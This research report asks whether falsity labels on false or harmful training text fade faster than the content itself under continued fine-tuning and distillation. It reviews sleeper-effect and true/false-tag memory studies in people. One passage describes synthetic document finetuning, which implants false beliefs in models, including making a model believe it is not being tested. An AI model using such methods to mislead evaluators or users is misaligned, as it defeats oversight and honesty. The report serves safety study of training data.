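# Does a falsity label fade faster than the false content through further training?

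## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Large language models learn from text, some of which is false or harmful. Developers can remove that text, or keep it and attach a falsity label, which is wording or a special token that marks a claim or document as false, fictional, unreliable or harmful. This report calls the labelled claim or behaviour the content. Models often go through more training later, so a label that works at first may not last. The question is whether the label's effect fades sooner than the content's effect when someone trains the model further or uses it to train another model.

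In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on sets of 40,000 generated documents, each set built around one false statement, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Researchers can use this method, called synthetic document finetuning, to make a model believe during a safety test that nobody is testing it, for example. In one variant, the team opened every document with a warning that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A developer might repeat this variant and then train the same model for several thousand more steps on customer-service chats and computer code, none of which mentions cakes.

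Before any of this training, the model answers 350°F when a user asks how hot the oven should be. Straight after training on the labelled documents, it should still answer 350°F if the label worked, and it may be able to report the 450°F figure as a false claim. If it answers 450°F at this point, the label has already failed and has no effect left to lose. After the chats and the code, the model may answer as before, or it may have forgotten both the figure and the warning, which does no harm. The question here is about a third possible outcome, in which the model switches to 450°F although it saw no new documents about cakes in between.

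Nobody seems to have trained a model on false content labeled as false, trained it further, and measured how much of both the label and the content remained. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from experiments that included only the labels or only the further training.

The suspicion comes from research on persuasion in people, which suggests a hypothesis about language models but is not evidence for it. In 1949 the psychologists Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, who had studied how US Army films affected soldiers, used "sleeper effect" to mean a change of opinion that grew with time instead of fading. Later researchers tied the term to messages that come with a discounting cue, which is information that gives people a reason to reject the message, such as an untrustworthy source. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) explained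 the effect by differential decay, in which the message and the cue push opinion in opposite directions with about equal force, but the cue's influence wears off faster. The nearest human counterpart to a falsity label is the warning on a fake news story. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same idea to these warnings, suggesting that a reader who later sees the story without its warning may believe it again.

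### How a model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable strengths of its internal connections. Training runs real text through the model and changes the weights so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

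$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. After each batch of text, an algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

Each such move is a training step, and $\eta$ sets its size. Whatever a model keeps from a document, both the label and the content, is the accumulated result of these steps.

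The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune that model on smaller, chosen data, such as a collection of radiological images. Many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. After release, developers often fine-tune the model again to update it without repeating pretraining, and anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open model can fine-tune it on their own data. Continued fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model on other data, such as the training on chats and code in the cake example.

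In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger and more powerful. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning written out by its large model R1. The student is trained on the teacher's outputs rather than the teacher's training documents, so a warning in those documents reaches the student only if it left some trace in the outputs. If the teacher mentions the 450°F figure in a recipe and omits the warning, the student gets an unlabelled document.

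### How a model forgets

During continued fine-tuning, the loss covers only the new text, so nothing in it keeps the weights at values that made the old text probable. Old abilities can therefore decline, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual explanation is that fitting new data overwrites weights that earlier tasks need, as *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the old knowledge is "destroyed" and can't be recovered without retraining.

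*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) separates two processes that make a model appear to forget. New training can shift the internal representations of many old facts in one common direction. This hides the facts but leaves the differences between their representations mostly intact, and reversing the shift recovers the facts. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact build up slowly and permanently erode it.

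So if the cake model answers 450°F after later training, the warning might still be in its weights but inaccessible. Likewise, a model that has stopped answering 450°F may still have that figure stored in its weights.

### Why a label can work in a prompt and fail in training

Suppose a user pastes one of the labelled cake documents into a prompt, the text a model receives at the time of use, and asks whether 450°F is right. The prompt then contains both the warning and the claim when the model computes its answer. Pretraining included many texts in which a warning discredits what follows, and the model can apply that pattern without any change to its weights.

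Training uses the same document differently. When the model reaches the token "450", giving that token more probability lowers the loss, even though the number is false. The warning above it is only part of the context the model uses to predict it. A model that predicts 450°F only below a warning would fit the labelled documents as well as one that predicts it wherever cakes and ovens come up, because every document with the false figure also carried the warning. The two models behave differently only when a user asks about cakes without a warning, and which one a developer gets depends on how the model generalises.

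The position of the label matters too. Most language models predict text from left to right, so a warning at the end of a document cannot change the loss on the claim above it. The model trains on the claim's tokens just as it would in an unlabelled document, and it also learns to predict a disclaimer after the claim. If the warning comes at the start, the model learns to predict the claim after a disclaimer.

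Fine-tuning is known to be sensitive to the order in which information appears. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) discusses a standard example, in which models fine-tuned on a sentence of the form "B's mother is A" fail to answer who A's son is, yet handle such reversals readily when the information is in the prompt. A warning at the top of a document may run into the same difficulty, because the model is trained to predict the claim after the warning, but must recall the warning from the claim when a user asks about cakes. This is a conjecture, since Lampinen and colleagues did not study falsity labels. A model may also learn a claim despite being able to recognise the warning about it. Slocum and colleagues report that the models in the cake experiments could identify the disclaimer when asked about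 a document's trustworthiness, and that training on such documents could still implant the claim.

### Three kinds of label, and two things that can fade

A generic marker is one string used on many documents, whatever their subject. The warning in the cake example is generic because it mentions synthetic documents and falsehood but not baking. A generic marker doesn't have to contain meaningful words. Slocum and colleagues routinely start their documents with a short neutral tag, which they leave out of the loss, so that the model learns to bring up the implanted topic after the tag and not in every conversation. The model learns what such a tag means from the documents it appears on. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) therefore mix true facts with false ones when they train a model to accept any fact inside a certain tag, so that the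 tag doesn't become a signal of falsehood.

A claim-specific warning identifies the statement and what is wrong with it. The longer disclaimer in the cake experiments summarises the invented story and points out which parts are false. A developer could also add the correct temperature, but training on the warning would then teach the model a competing claim as well. If the model later answered 350°F, that might be due more to the competing claim than to the label.

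A harm tag marks text that a developer does not want the model to imitate, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon. The relevant test is whether the model produces that kind of text when the tag is absent, rather than whether it believes the text, which may be accurate.

Later training could damage a model's knowledge of what a label means, or it could leave that knowledge intact and damage the link between the label and one particular claim. A developer can tell these apart with two tests after the later training on chats and code. In the first, the developer puts the old marker on a new claim. If the model treats the claim as doubtful, it still knows what the marker means. In the second, the developer asks about cakes with no marker anywhere. If the model answered 350°F earlier and now answers 450°F, it no longer uses the link. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

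*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, draws a similar distinction for human memory. It separates forgetting, in which the traces of a discounting cue (such as an untrustworthy source) disappear, from dissociation, in which the cue stays in memory but people retrieve it less easily in connection with the topic. Losing a marker's meaning corresponds only roughly to forgetting, because people who forget a source still know what an untrustworthy source is. Losing the link matches dissociation much more closely.

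The link between the label and the claim may be weaker than the label's meaning. The word "false" appears throughout pretraining data and in most later data, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to erase its meaning, but only the cake documents connect "false" to 450°F. An invented tag lacks this support from ordinary language, but every document that carries it, on any subject, reinforces its meaning, while only the cake documents connect it to cakes.

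The model also gets more varied practice with the false content than with the link between that content and its label, because the documents restate the false temperature in many wordings and settings but repeat the generic warning in the same sentence each time. However, pretraining taught the model that cakes bake at 350°F. This knowledge supports the same answer as the label, so the model could still answer correctly even if the label stopped having any effect. An invented claim about an obscure company or a recent event would not conflict with prior knowledge in this way. These arguments are based on what the training data contain, and only measurement can settle how much each factor matters.

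### Why the answer matters

The main alternative to labelling false text is removing it. According to the International AI Safety Report, developers often filter harmful content out of their training data, and careful selection can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Removal avoids the risk that a model will retain a text's content but forget its label. But it can also discard useful text, because a fact-check has to repeat the rumour it corrects and a history of propaganda has to quote some. A model that has never trained on fraudulent emails may also be worse at spotting them. These are good reasons to keep such text and label it, and a developer who trains on the open web will include a good deal of it without choosing to.

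If the false content fades at least as fast as its label, a developer can test the model once, when training ends, and expect later fine-tuning not to make the result worse. If the label fades first, a model can pass that test and still produce the false claim or the harmful behaviour later, after fine-tuning on harmless-looking data that nobody would think to check for the claim. With open-weight models, the original developer may never learn of this and cannot recall the weights. A label that fails immediately is a smaller problem, because the first test reveals the failure and the developer can still remove the text. If a label works at first and then fades, developers would have to repeat the test after every round of fine-tuning and on every student model, including those that other people train.

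## When does a discounted message gain influence in people?

The first evidence for a sleeper effect came from *Why We Fight*, a series of films that the US Army showed its soldiers during the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield asked some soldiers for their opinions five days after they saw a film and others nine weeks after, and compared both groups with soldiers who had not seen it. The opinions of viewers and non-viewers differed more at nine weeks than at five days, even though persuasion usually wears off.

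The three psychologists offered four explanations, and the one that shaped later research was about memory. Soldiers may have distrusted the motives behind an Army film and resisted its message. But people tend to forget where they learned something sooner than they forget what they learned, so after nine weeks the soldiers would have remembered the message but forgotten the source that had made them resist it. The data behind this idea were thin. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) pointed out in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* that the finding rested on only some of the opinion questions, and that the original team gave no rule for predicting which ones.

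### Did people forget the source?

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave different readers identical articles attributed to different sources. Yale students read a booklet of four articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its author or publication. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom about 94% of the class had rated trustworthy in an earlier questionnaire. Others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which about 1% trusted. The students answered questions about facts and opinions immediately after reading and again four weeks later.

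The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly for the trusted ones and 81.5% for the distrusted ones. But their opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was distrusted. So the students had learned the content they discounted, which they would have to do for it to influence them later.

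Over the next four weeks the trusted sources lost influence, while the distrusted ones held steady or gained a little. Kumkale and Albarracín later estimated the gains for the four topics at 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations. (Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) All four estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero change.

Most of the students could still name the source after four weeks, which counted against the explanation that they had forgotten it. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which people remember the source but it stops coming to mind when they think about the topic. In 1953 Kelman and Hovland reminded some people of an untrustworthy source just before asking for their opinions a second time. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the reminded group and rose by 0.11 in the other, though again neither change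 was clearly different from zero. This fits dissociation, but a reminder should work just as well on people who have forgotten the source completely, so the result does little to distinguish the two explanations.

The recall result may not have been so damaging to the forgetting explanation either. Kumkale and Albarracín object that Hovland and Weiss pooled their recall figures across conditions that did and did not show a delayed rise in agreement. The forgetting explanation depends on whether people forgot the source in the conditions where agreement rose, which can't be determined from the pooled figure.

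### Rising agreement, closing gaps and fading backlash

Much of the later dispute was about what should count as a sleeper effect. Suppose people who have never seen a message rate their agreement with its claim at 5 on a 15-point scale. Another group reads the message with a discounting cue and also answers 5, then answers 7 a month later. This is an absolute sleeper effect, because agreement rose, provided the first group stays near 5. If it doesn't, opinion may have drifted for an unrelated reason.

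Now suppose that readers who got the message from a trusted source fall from 10 to 7, while readers who got it from a distrusted source stay at 6. This is a relative sleeper effect because the gap between the groups has narrowed. It narrowed only because the first group's score fell, so the discounted message has not gained influence.

In a boomerang effect, the message backfires and lowers its readers' agreement to 3, and their agreement returns to 5 a month later. This rise is as large as in the absolute case, but it happens only because the message has lost its initial negative influence.

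The worry about falsity labels concerns the absolute pattern. If a model trained on unlabelled documents about baking at 450°F drifts back to 350°F, while a model trained on the labelled version stays at 350°F throughout, the label makes less difference than it did at first, but no false belief has returned.

### Null results, and the conditions for a fair test

By the early 1970s, reviewers had begun to doubt the effect. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, concluded that it might appear only in restrictive designs that grouped people by personality. Gillig and Greenwald noted that about three quarters of the recent survey textbooks on their own shelves treated the effect as established. Yet no experiment since the Army study had reported a statistically significant rise in agreement with a message from a low-credibility source, though experiments had repeatedly found the relative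 pattern.

Gillig and Greenwald wanted to use the sleeper effect to study something else, but kept failing to produce it. In seven replications with 656 people, they showed videotaped messages that attacked the widespread use of penicillin, attacked routine medical check-ups, or recommended massive daily doses of vitamin C. In the first two replications, the discounting cue was the speaker, a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. From the third onwards, they told people that the content was not necessarily drawn from factual material, which is a mild falsity label.

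Ten to fourteen days later, agreement with the discounted messages had barely moved. The series had a 95% chance of detecting a true rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. In the replications that also included a trusted source, that source's influence fell significantly among people who had not heard counterarguments beforehand, so the gap between trusted and discounted messages narrowed as usual. Agreement with the vitamin C message did rise, but the message had backfired at first. Even after the delay, its audience agreed with it less than people who had never heard it, and without that comparison group the rise would have looked like a sleeper effect.

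Gruder and colleagues (1978) argued in *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect* that most of the failed experiments had not tested the effect properly. They set four conditions for a test of dissociation: the message must be strongly persuasive on its own, the cue must completely cancel that persuasion at first, the cue and message must later become separated in memory, and this must happen while the message still has some influence. A weak message leaves no persuasion to recover later. If the cue is weak, people are already persuaded at the start, so their agreement has little room to rise.

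Their main message was an article against a four-day working week. Readers underlined its important arguments, read a disclaimer at the end, rated how trustworthy the source was, and then gave their opinions. In the second experiment, the team varied the cue. Some readers got an editor's note calling the conclusion false, some got an article with pushy phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", meant to provoke resistance, and some got both. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated the figures below from the results, in standard deviations.

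| Discounting cue | Persuasion remaining at first | Later change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Note calling the conclusion false without restating it | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Pushy phrases only | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Note restating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Restating note and pushy phrases | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Non-restating note and pushy phrases | 0.07 | 0.44 |

The more the cue suppressed persuasion at first, the more agreement rose later, as Gruder and colleagues had predicted. The rise is clearly above zero only in the last two rows. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because the first opinion score goes into both columns. A group that happened to score low the first time would appear to show strong suppression and would also tend to show a later rise.

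The result also depended on the topic. In the team's first experiment, the article on the working week produced a rise of 0.44, but a second article, against a law letting drivers turn right at a red light, produced none. The cue had not fully suppressed the second article's influence initially, so the lack of a rise is consistent with the four conditions.

### Seventeen experiments on where to put the cue

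Pratkanis and colleagues suspected that the effect was real but too small for ordinary experiments to detect. In their first 16 experiments, they showed 478 people many short messages on computer terminals, in sessions of up to an hour. They measured delay by the number of other screens a person worked through between a message and the question about it. This somewhat resembles continued fine-tuning, where other material, not elapsed time, separates the first test from the second, though it may seem a poor substitute for weeks of ordinary life.

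In the first four experiments, people read praise for invented brands, with either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or the manufacturer named as the source at the top of the screen. The relative pattern appeared in all four experiments, without the absolute one. The team then noticed that Gruder and colleagues had put their cue after the message, while almost everyone else had put it before. In Experiment 7 they varied the cue's position. Agreement rose over the delay when the manufacturer's name came two screens after the message, fell when it came two screens before, and showed no trend when both were on the same screen.

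A near-exact repeat, Experiment 12, did not reproduce the rise. Experiment 10 produced a rise with the cue *before* the message, but it disappeared in Experiment 11. Results this inconsistent are about what one would expect from a very small effect, or from none, so the pooled figures are more informative than any single experiment. The 16 experiments included 26 tests of the sleeper effect. Five showed a significant rise, four of them with the cue after the message. The average effect was *d* = .065 for the 13 conditions with the cue after the message and −.016 for the 13 with the cue before or alongside it. Here *d* is the slope of opinion over the delay, divided by the standard deviation of that slope. The .065 is statistically reliable but only about a third of what counts as a small effect.

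Four of these experiments show how hard it is to get message and cue into balance:

- In Experiment 13, readers wrote down each message's best argument. This made the messages more persuasive, but the source then stopped making any difference, so the cue had suppressed nothing that could return.
- Experiment 14 added a rating of the source's trustworthiness straight after the cue. Agreement was low at first and rose later, with borderline significance.
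- Experiment 15 used longer, stronger messages, and these overpowered the cue again.
- Experiment 16 first taught people at some length to be wary of unreliable sources. The cue now worked, and agreement rose over the shorter delays and then fell again over the longer ones.

The fall in Experiment 16 is easy to overlook. A message also loses influence, but later than its cue does. A sleeper effect may therefore be temporary, and a test run too early or too late can miss it.

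Experiment 17 switched from computers to paper and repeated the 1978 study. Four hundred students took part, and interviewers reached 294 of them by telephone about six weeks later, without mentioning the first session. Some had read the 1,000-word article on the working week and then the editor's note, which said that new research had shown the conclusion to be false. Others had read the note before the article, and others had read a 300-word version of the article followed by the note. Of two more groups, one read the article without the note and the other read an unrelated article.

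When the note came after the full article, readers' opinions at first matched those of people who had never seen the article, but six weeks later they had moved significantly towards the article's position. With the short article, this shift was only marginal. Readers who saw the note first were moderately persuaded from the start and drifted back slightly. The article without a discounting note persuaded people most at first, then lost much of its effect. At the six-week interview, half of those who had read the article mentioned the experiment as a recent source of information on the topic, but only 8.4% could correctly state the content of the editor's note.

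This is the best single demonstration of the effect, but it used only one article, about the four-day week. Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledge that this topic may be unusually suitable, and that a wider range of topics might have reduced the effect to the size found in their computer experiments.

### Why the cue might fade first

Dissociation alone does not explain why order should matter, because if the link between a message and its cue weakens by itself, it should do so whichever came first. Pratkanis and colleagues therefore preferred differential decay, in which the cue acts as a second, opposing message. They drew on a 1959 experiment by Miller and Campbell, in which people received two opposing messages in close succession. People leaned towards the second message when asked immediately and towards the first when asked later.

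A discounting cue that comes after the message has a strong effect at first but fades quickly, while the message fades slowly. For agreement with the message to rise, people must also have failed to combine the two into a single judgement when they first encountered them. If the cue comes first, people are more likely to argue with the message as they read it. They then store the message and their doubts together, so the doubts are less likely to fade before the message does.

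Unlike the two rival explanations, differential decay does not require a failure of recall. A person might clearly remember reading both the article and the editor's note, even though the note no longer affects what they think about the working week. Good recall of a warning would therefore not show that the warning still affects their beliefs.

Experiment 17 does not fully fit this explanation. Readers who saw the note first were *more* persuaded immediately after reading than readers who saw it last, which would be surprising if the note had made them argue against every paragraph. A simpler explanation is that a warning reduces persuasion less when it comes before the message than after it. An early warning would then not fully cancel the message at first, as the effect requires, and agreement would have less room to rise. Kumkale and Albarracín found some support for this across studies.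 The strength of the initial suppression explained part of the advantage of putting the cue last, though their formal test of that link fell short of significance.

They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the three explanations, because an experimenter cannot show that a memory is gone rather than hard to retrieve. Pratkanis and colleagues concede that dissociation could explain the order effect if a late cue somehow separates from the message more easily. The order effect may not carry over to language models, because it depends on readers who argue with the message or suspend judgement as they read, and nothing in the training loss obviously corresponds to that.

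### How large is the effect across studies?

Kumkale and Albarracín gathered 24 reports containing 72 separate data sets, with about 2,500 people in the groups that received a discounting cue. On average, agreement in those groups rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first and second measurements, the same as among people who had seen no message. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by about 0.21 over the same period. Overall, half a century of experiments shows a relative sleeper effect but no absolute one.

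The change varied a good deal around this average, however. When the cue came before the message, the change was close to zero whatever else the experimenters did. When the cue came after the message, agreement rose by about 0.25 among people who had read the message more than once, cared about the outcome or already knew the subject. This was significantly more than the 0.08 among people who saw no message, so under these conditions the effect is absolute. The analysis included 12 of the 17 experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, and the result held without them. The spread of results also gave no sign that researchers had left failed studies unpublished.

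In two experiments, a discounted message gained influence among people who thought about it more carefully. Mazursky and Schul (1988) had people read about a new car and then a disclaimer. Agreement rose by 0.59 among people asked to imagine driving the car and think about the arguments, but fell by 0.26 among those without such instructions. Priester and colleagues (1999) found a similar split between people who habitually enjoy thinking and people who don't, though they had too few participants for precise estimates. Careful readers are probably more at risk because they still remember the arguments later.

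The later rise in influence also differed by kind of cue. It was 0.22 for notes declaring a message false and 0.02 for descriptions of an untrustworthy source. This is the comparison closest to falsity labels, but it is confounded because every such note came after its message, while most source descriptions came before. Among cues that came after the message, the notes still seemed to produce a larger rise than untrustworthy sources (about 0.09), but the difference was not quite significant.

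Although most researchers explain the effect by memory, only 11 of the data sets reported how many people could recall the cue at the second measurement. Agreement rose more where fewer people could recall the cue, as all the explanations would predict. People also forgot a lot of the message. The length of the delay made no detectable difference to the rise in agreement, perhaps because people forget more of both the message and the cue over longer delays.

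This evidence supports a small effect under demanding conditions. A discounted message can gain influence if it is strong enough to last and if something presented after it suppresses almost all of its effect at first. Under most other conditions, people's agreement with a discounted message stays roughly the same. Even the 0.25 estimate is somewhat uncertain, because Kumkale and Albarracín could compare order and attention only between studies, not within one. They call for single experiments that vary both.

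### When the source outlasts the arguments

All of this research assumed that the influence of the source fades while that of the arguments lasts. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) also tested the reverse case, weak arguments from a credible source. 215 students saw two advertisements for an invented party in a student election, one setting out its policies and the other introducing its candidates. About half saw strong policies from unimpressive candidates, and the rest saw weak policies (such as online cameras showing the queue at the registrar's office) from impressive ones. The strengths and weaknesses offset each other, so both groups began close to neutral.

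After recording these first opinions, the researchers asked each student questions about either the policies or the candidates, and measured opinions again 45 minutes later. Opinions rose if the questions had been about the strong part of the message and fell if they had been about the weak part. On a scale from −5 to +5, students shown strong policies and poor candidates moved up by 0.55 after questions about the policies and down by 0.53 after questions about the candidates. Students shown weak policies and good candidates moved up by 0.40 after questions about the candidates and down by 0.26, a marginal change, after questions about the policies. The order of the two advertisements had no effect, which suggests that putting the cue last may have worked in earlier studies because it kept people's attention on the arguments.

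A second experiment, with 74 students, gave broadly similar results when the researchers directed attention during the reading. Students later recalled more of what they had focused on, and this difference in recall statistically accounted for the shifts in opinion. But the same analysis also fitted the reverse order, in which the new opinions influenced recall. In a third experiment, students in Turkey read an eminent professor's weak arguments for their country joining the European Union. A week later, agreement had risen by 0.44 among students who had first rated the professor's expertise and had hardly changed among those who had not.

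Albarracín and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2004 data and found that agreement rose by 0.13 standard deviations where experimenters had described the distrusted source briefly, and not at all where they had described it at length. Similarly, in an older study by Weber, agreement fell by 0.76 over seven weeks when the message named its source 22 times and barely changed when it named the source twice, although the two versions had not differed after three weeks. A discounting cue therefore seems to fade first when it is short and people pay it little attention, as with a one-line disclaimer under a long and interesting article, but it does not have to fade first.

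### Evidence since 2020

Direct replications have been rare. For the master's thesis *Reviving the Sleeper Effect*, Riffat (2024) recruited 200 people online and varied the order of message and cue, the credibility of the cue, and whether people read the message once or twice. The final measurement came after one week. Riffat predicted that agreement would rise among people who read the message twice and saw the cue afterwards, but it did not. People who read the message once agreed with it more throughout than people who read it twice. The missing rise is weaker evidence against the effect than it would otherwise be, because Riffat standardised the attitude scores and gives this as the reason no change over time appeared within groups.

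Other recent research assumes that the sleeper effect occurs. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026), a study of why corrected misinformation keeps affecting people's reasoning, included a 45-minute delay to give any temporary link between a claim and its source's credibility time to dissolve. The length of the delay was based on the 2017 experiments, where the direction of the change depended on what people had been thinking about.

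The 2020 study *Source memory for advertisements* comes closer to a new test. Participants read product claims labelled either as advertising or as coming from a trustworthy product test. They rated each claim's credibility when they first read it and again in a later test phase. The advertising label lowered credibility strongly at first and much less later. But average ratings fell between the two phases, so the gap may have narrowed mainly because the trusted claims lost credibility, which would make this another relative sleeper effect.

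## Do people forget that a claim was marked false?

Most sleeper-effect experiments discredited a whole message, either through its source or with a note. Psychologists have also studied labels on individual claims, by showing people statements labeled "true" or "false" and testing them later.

A person who later believes a claim they saw marked "false" may have forgotten the mark, or may no longer think of it when they recall the claim, as can happen with a discounting cue. Or the claim may have become so familiar that it feels true, and their memory of the mark may be too weak to overcome that feeling. Few experiments cleanly separate these explanations.

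### Accepting first, rejecting later

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) revived a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people can understand an idea before deciding whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes an extra step. The paper compares the mind to a library. In Descartes's library, the staff put red tags on fiction and blue tags on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has checked. In Spinoza's library, they tag only fiction, so a novel that has lost its tag looks like nonfiction.

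The two accounts predict different results when something interrupts the tagging. In the first experiment, 35 students read 28 statements about invented words presented as Hopi, such as "a twyrin is a doctor". The word "true" or "false" followed about two thirds of the statements. On some of these trials, a tone sounded just afterwards, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end of the session, they correctly identified 55% of the false statements when nothing had interrupted them and 35% when the tone had. The tone made no real difference to true statements (55% without it and 58% with it).

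In a second experiment, students watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was genuine. Interruption cut correct identification of the false smiles from 65% to 35%, and being told beforehand rather than afterward made no detectable difference. The position of the cue did matter in the sleeper-effect experiments, but with usable data from only 18 students, a modest effect of order could easily have gone unnoticed here.

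In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested more consequential judgements. People read false information about a criminal defendant or a college student, then chose the defendant's sentence or said how much they liked the student. Those who read it under mental load or time pressure were more likely to believe it.

All of these experiments disrupted people while they were taking in the mark, so they show that marks can fail to register but provide little evidence about whether registered marks later fade. The disagreement still matters for fading, because a person who forgets a "false" mark would end up believing the claim on Spinoza's account, but neither believing nor disbelieving it on Descartes's.

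### Memory or guesswork?

Students in Gilbert's test who forgot how a statement was marked could have guessed "true". Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection. Of the statements they had never seen, students wrongly called 8% false and only 3% true, which suggests they had no general habit of guessing "true". But people may guess differently about statements they recognise.

*Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. The 208 participants saw 60 claims about invented products, such as a jam made without additives. In one group, 36 claims carried a green "true" badge, 12 carried a red "false" badge and 12 had no badge. The other group saw 36 "false" badges and 12 "true" ones. Everyone then read a list of 90 claims, said which ones they had seen before, and tried to recall the badge on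 each of those.

In the model, a person recognises a claim marked "false" with probability $D$ and, having recognised it, remembers the badge with probability $d$. The chance that the person wrongly calls the claim true is

$$P(\text{"true"}) = D(1-d)\,a + (1-D)\,g.$$

Here $a$ is the chance that a person who recognises a claim but has forgotten its badge guesses "true", and $g$ is the chance that a person who doesn't recognise a claim guesses both that it is old and that it had a "true" badge.

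People remembered "true" and "false" badges about equally well. If they tagged only falsehoods, they should have remembered "false" badges better. The estimates of $d$ were 0.62 for "true" and 0.66 for "false" in the group that saw mostly true claims, and 0.61 and 0.57 in the group that saw mostly false ones. The groups differed in how they guessed when they recognised a claim but had forgotten its badge. They could guess "true", "false" or no badge, and they guessed "true" about 38% of the time in the mostly true group and 20% in the mostly false group.

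With these estimates, the formula implies that the first group judged about 13% of the claims marked "false" to be true, compared with 7% in the second group. Yet the first group remembered the "false" badges better, if anything. So the number of false claims that people later call true is a poor measure of how many badges they have forgotten.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder had reached similar conclusions in 2013 and 2019 with trivia statements. With Hopi-style vocabulary, they found that people were better at remembering that a statement was true than that it was false, the reverse of what Gilbert's account predicts. This may be because such statements are informative only when true, a possibility Hasson and colleagues raised in 2005. Learning that a "monishna" is *not* a star tells you almost nothing, so there is little reason to remember it.

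Some newer evidence favours Gilbert's idea that people believe what they read by default. In *Illusory implications* (2025), people saw statements in passing, such as that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, and later rated the truth of related claims, such as that it continued during the world wars. The earlier statements raised or lowered these ratings depending on what they implied, whereas familiarity alone should only have raised them. This doesn't show that people store falsity differently from truth. They could well mark statements as true or false in memory and, after losing a mark, fall back on their normal assumption, which in everyday life is usually that a statement is true.

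### When a warning makes a claim familiar

Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1992 Begg, Anas and Farinacci explained this by two opposing processes, according to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025). Familiarity inclines people to accept a statement, unless they recollect details, such as an unreliable source, that override the feeling. Begg's team also found the effect for statements that were labelled false when people first saw them.

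*Reading is believing* reports a similar pattern with sources. Undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source, and the statements they had read several times seemed more valid to them regardless of source. This happened at various delays, even though repetition also helped the students remember the sources.

A warning has to mention the claim it warns against, so it may make the claim more familiar. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*. They showed 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86 a series of health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". Each claim stayed on screen for five seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once and others three times, always with the same verdict. Half an hour or three days later, participants saw the claims again among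 new ones and answered "true", "false" or "new".

| Group and delay | False claims called true after one warning | After three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, 3 days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, 3 days | 24% | 14% |

Extra warnings helped older adults at first, so they must have registered the marks. Three days later, the extra warnings made their judgments worse. Skurnik and colleagues conclude that the older adults had forgotten the marks by then but still found the claims familiar. They see this as a problem for the accept-then-tag account, in which repeating a warning should attach the tag more firmly and so should not make later judgments worse. The older adults were not simply answering at random after forgetting the marks, because they did not become equally likely to call true claims false.

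The experiment had only about 16 older adults at each delay. Some of the "true" answers could be the guesses that Nadarevic and Bell describe, although Skurnik's explanation also depends on people guessing "true" because a claim feels familiar. Participants may also have remembered the mark but not used it. The test can't rule this out because they judged the claims without separately reporting how each had been marked. Familiarity alone can't explain the results either, since repetition presumably made the claims more familiar to younger adults too, and it helped them at both delays.

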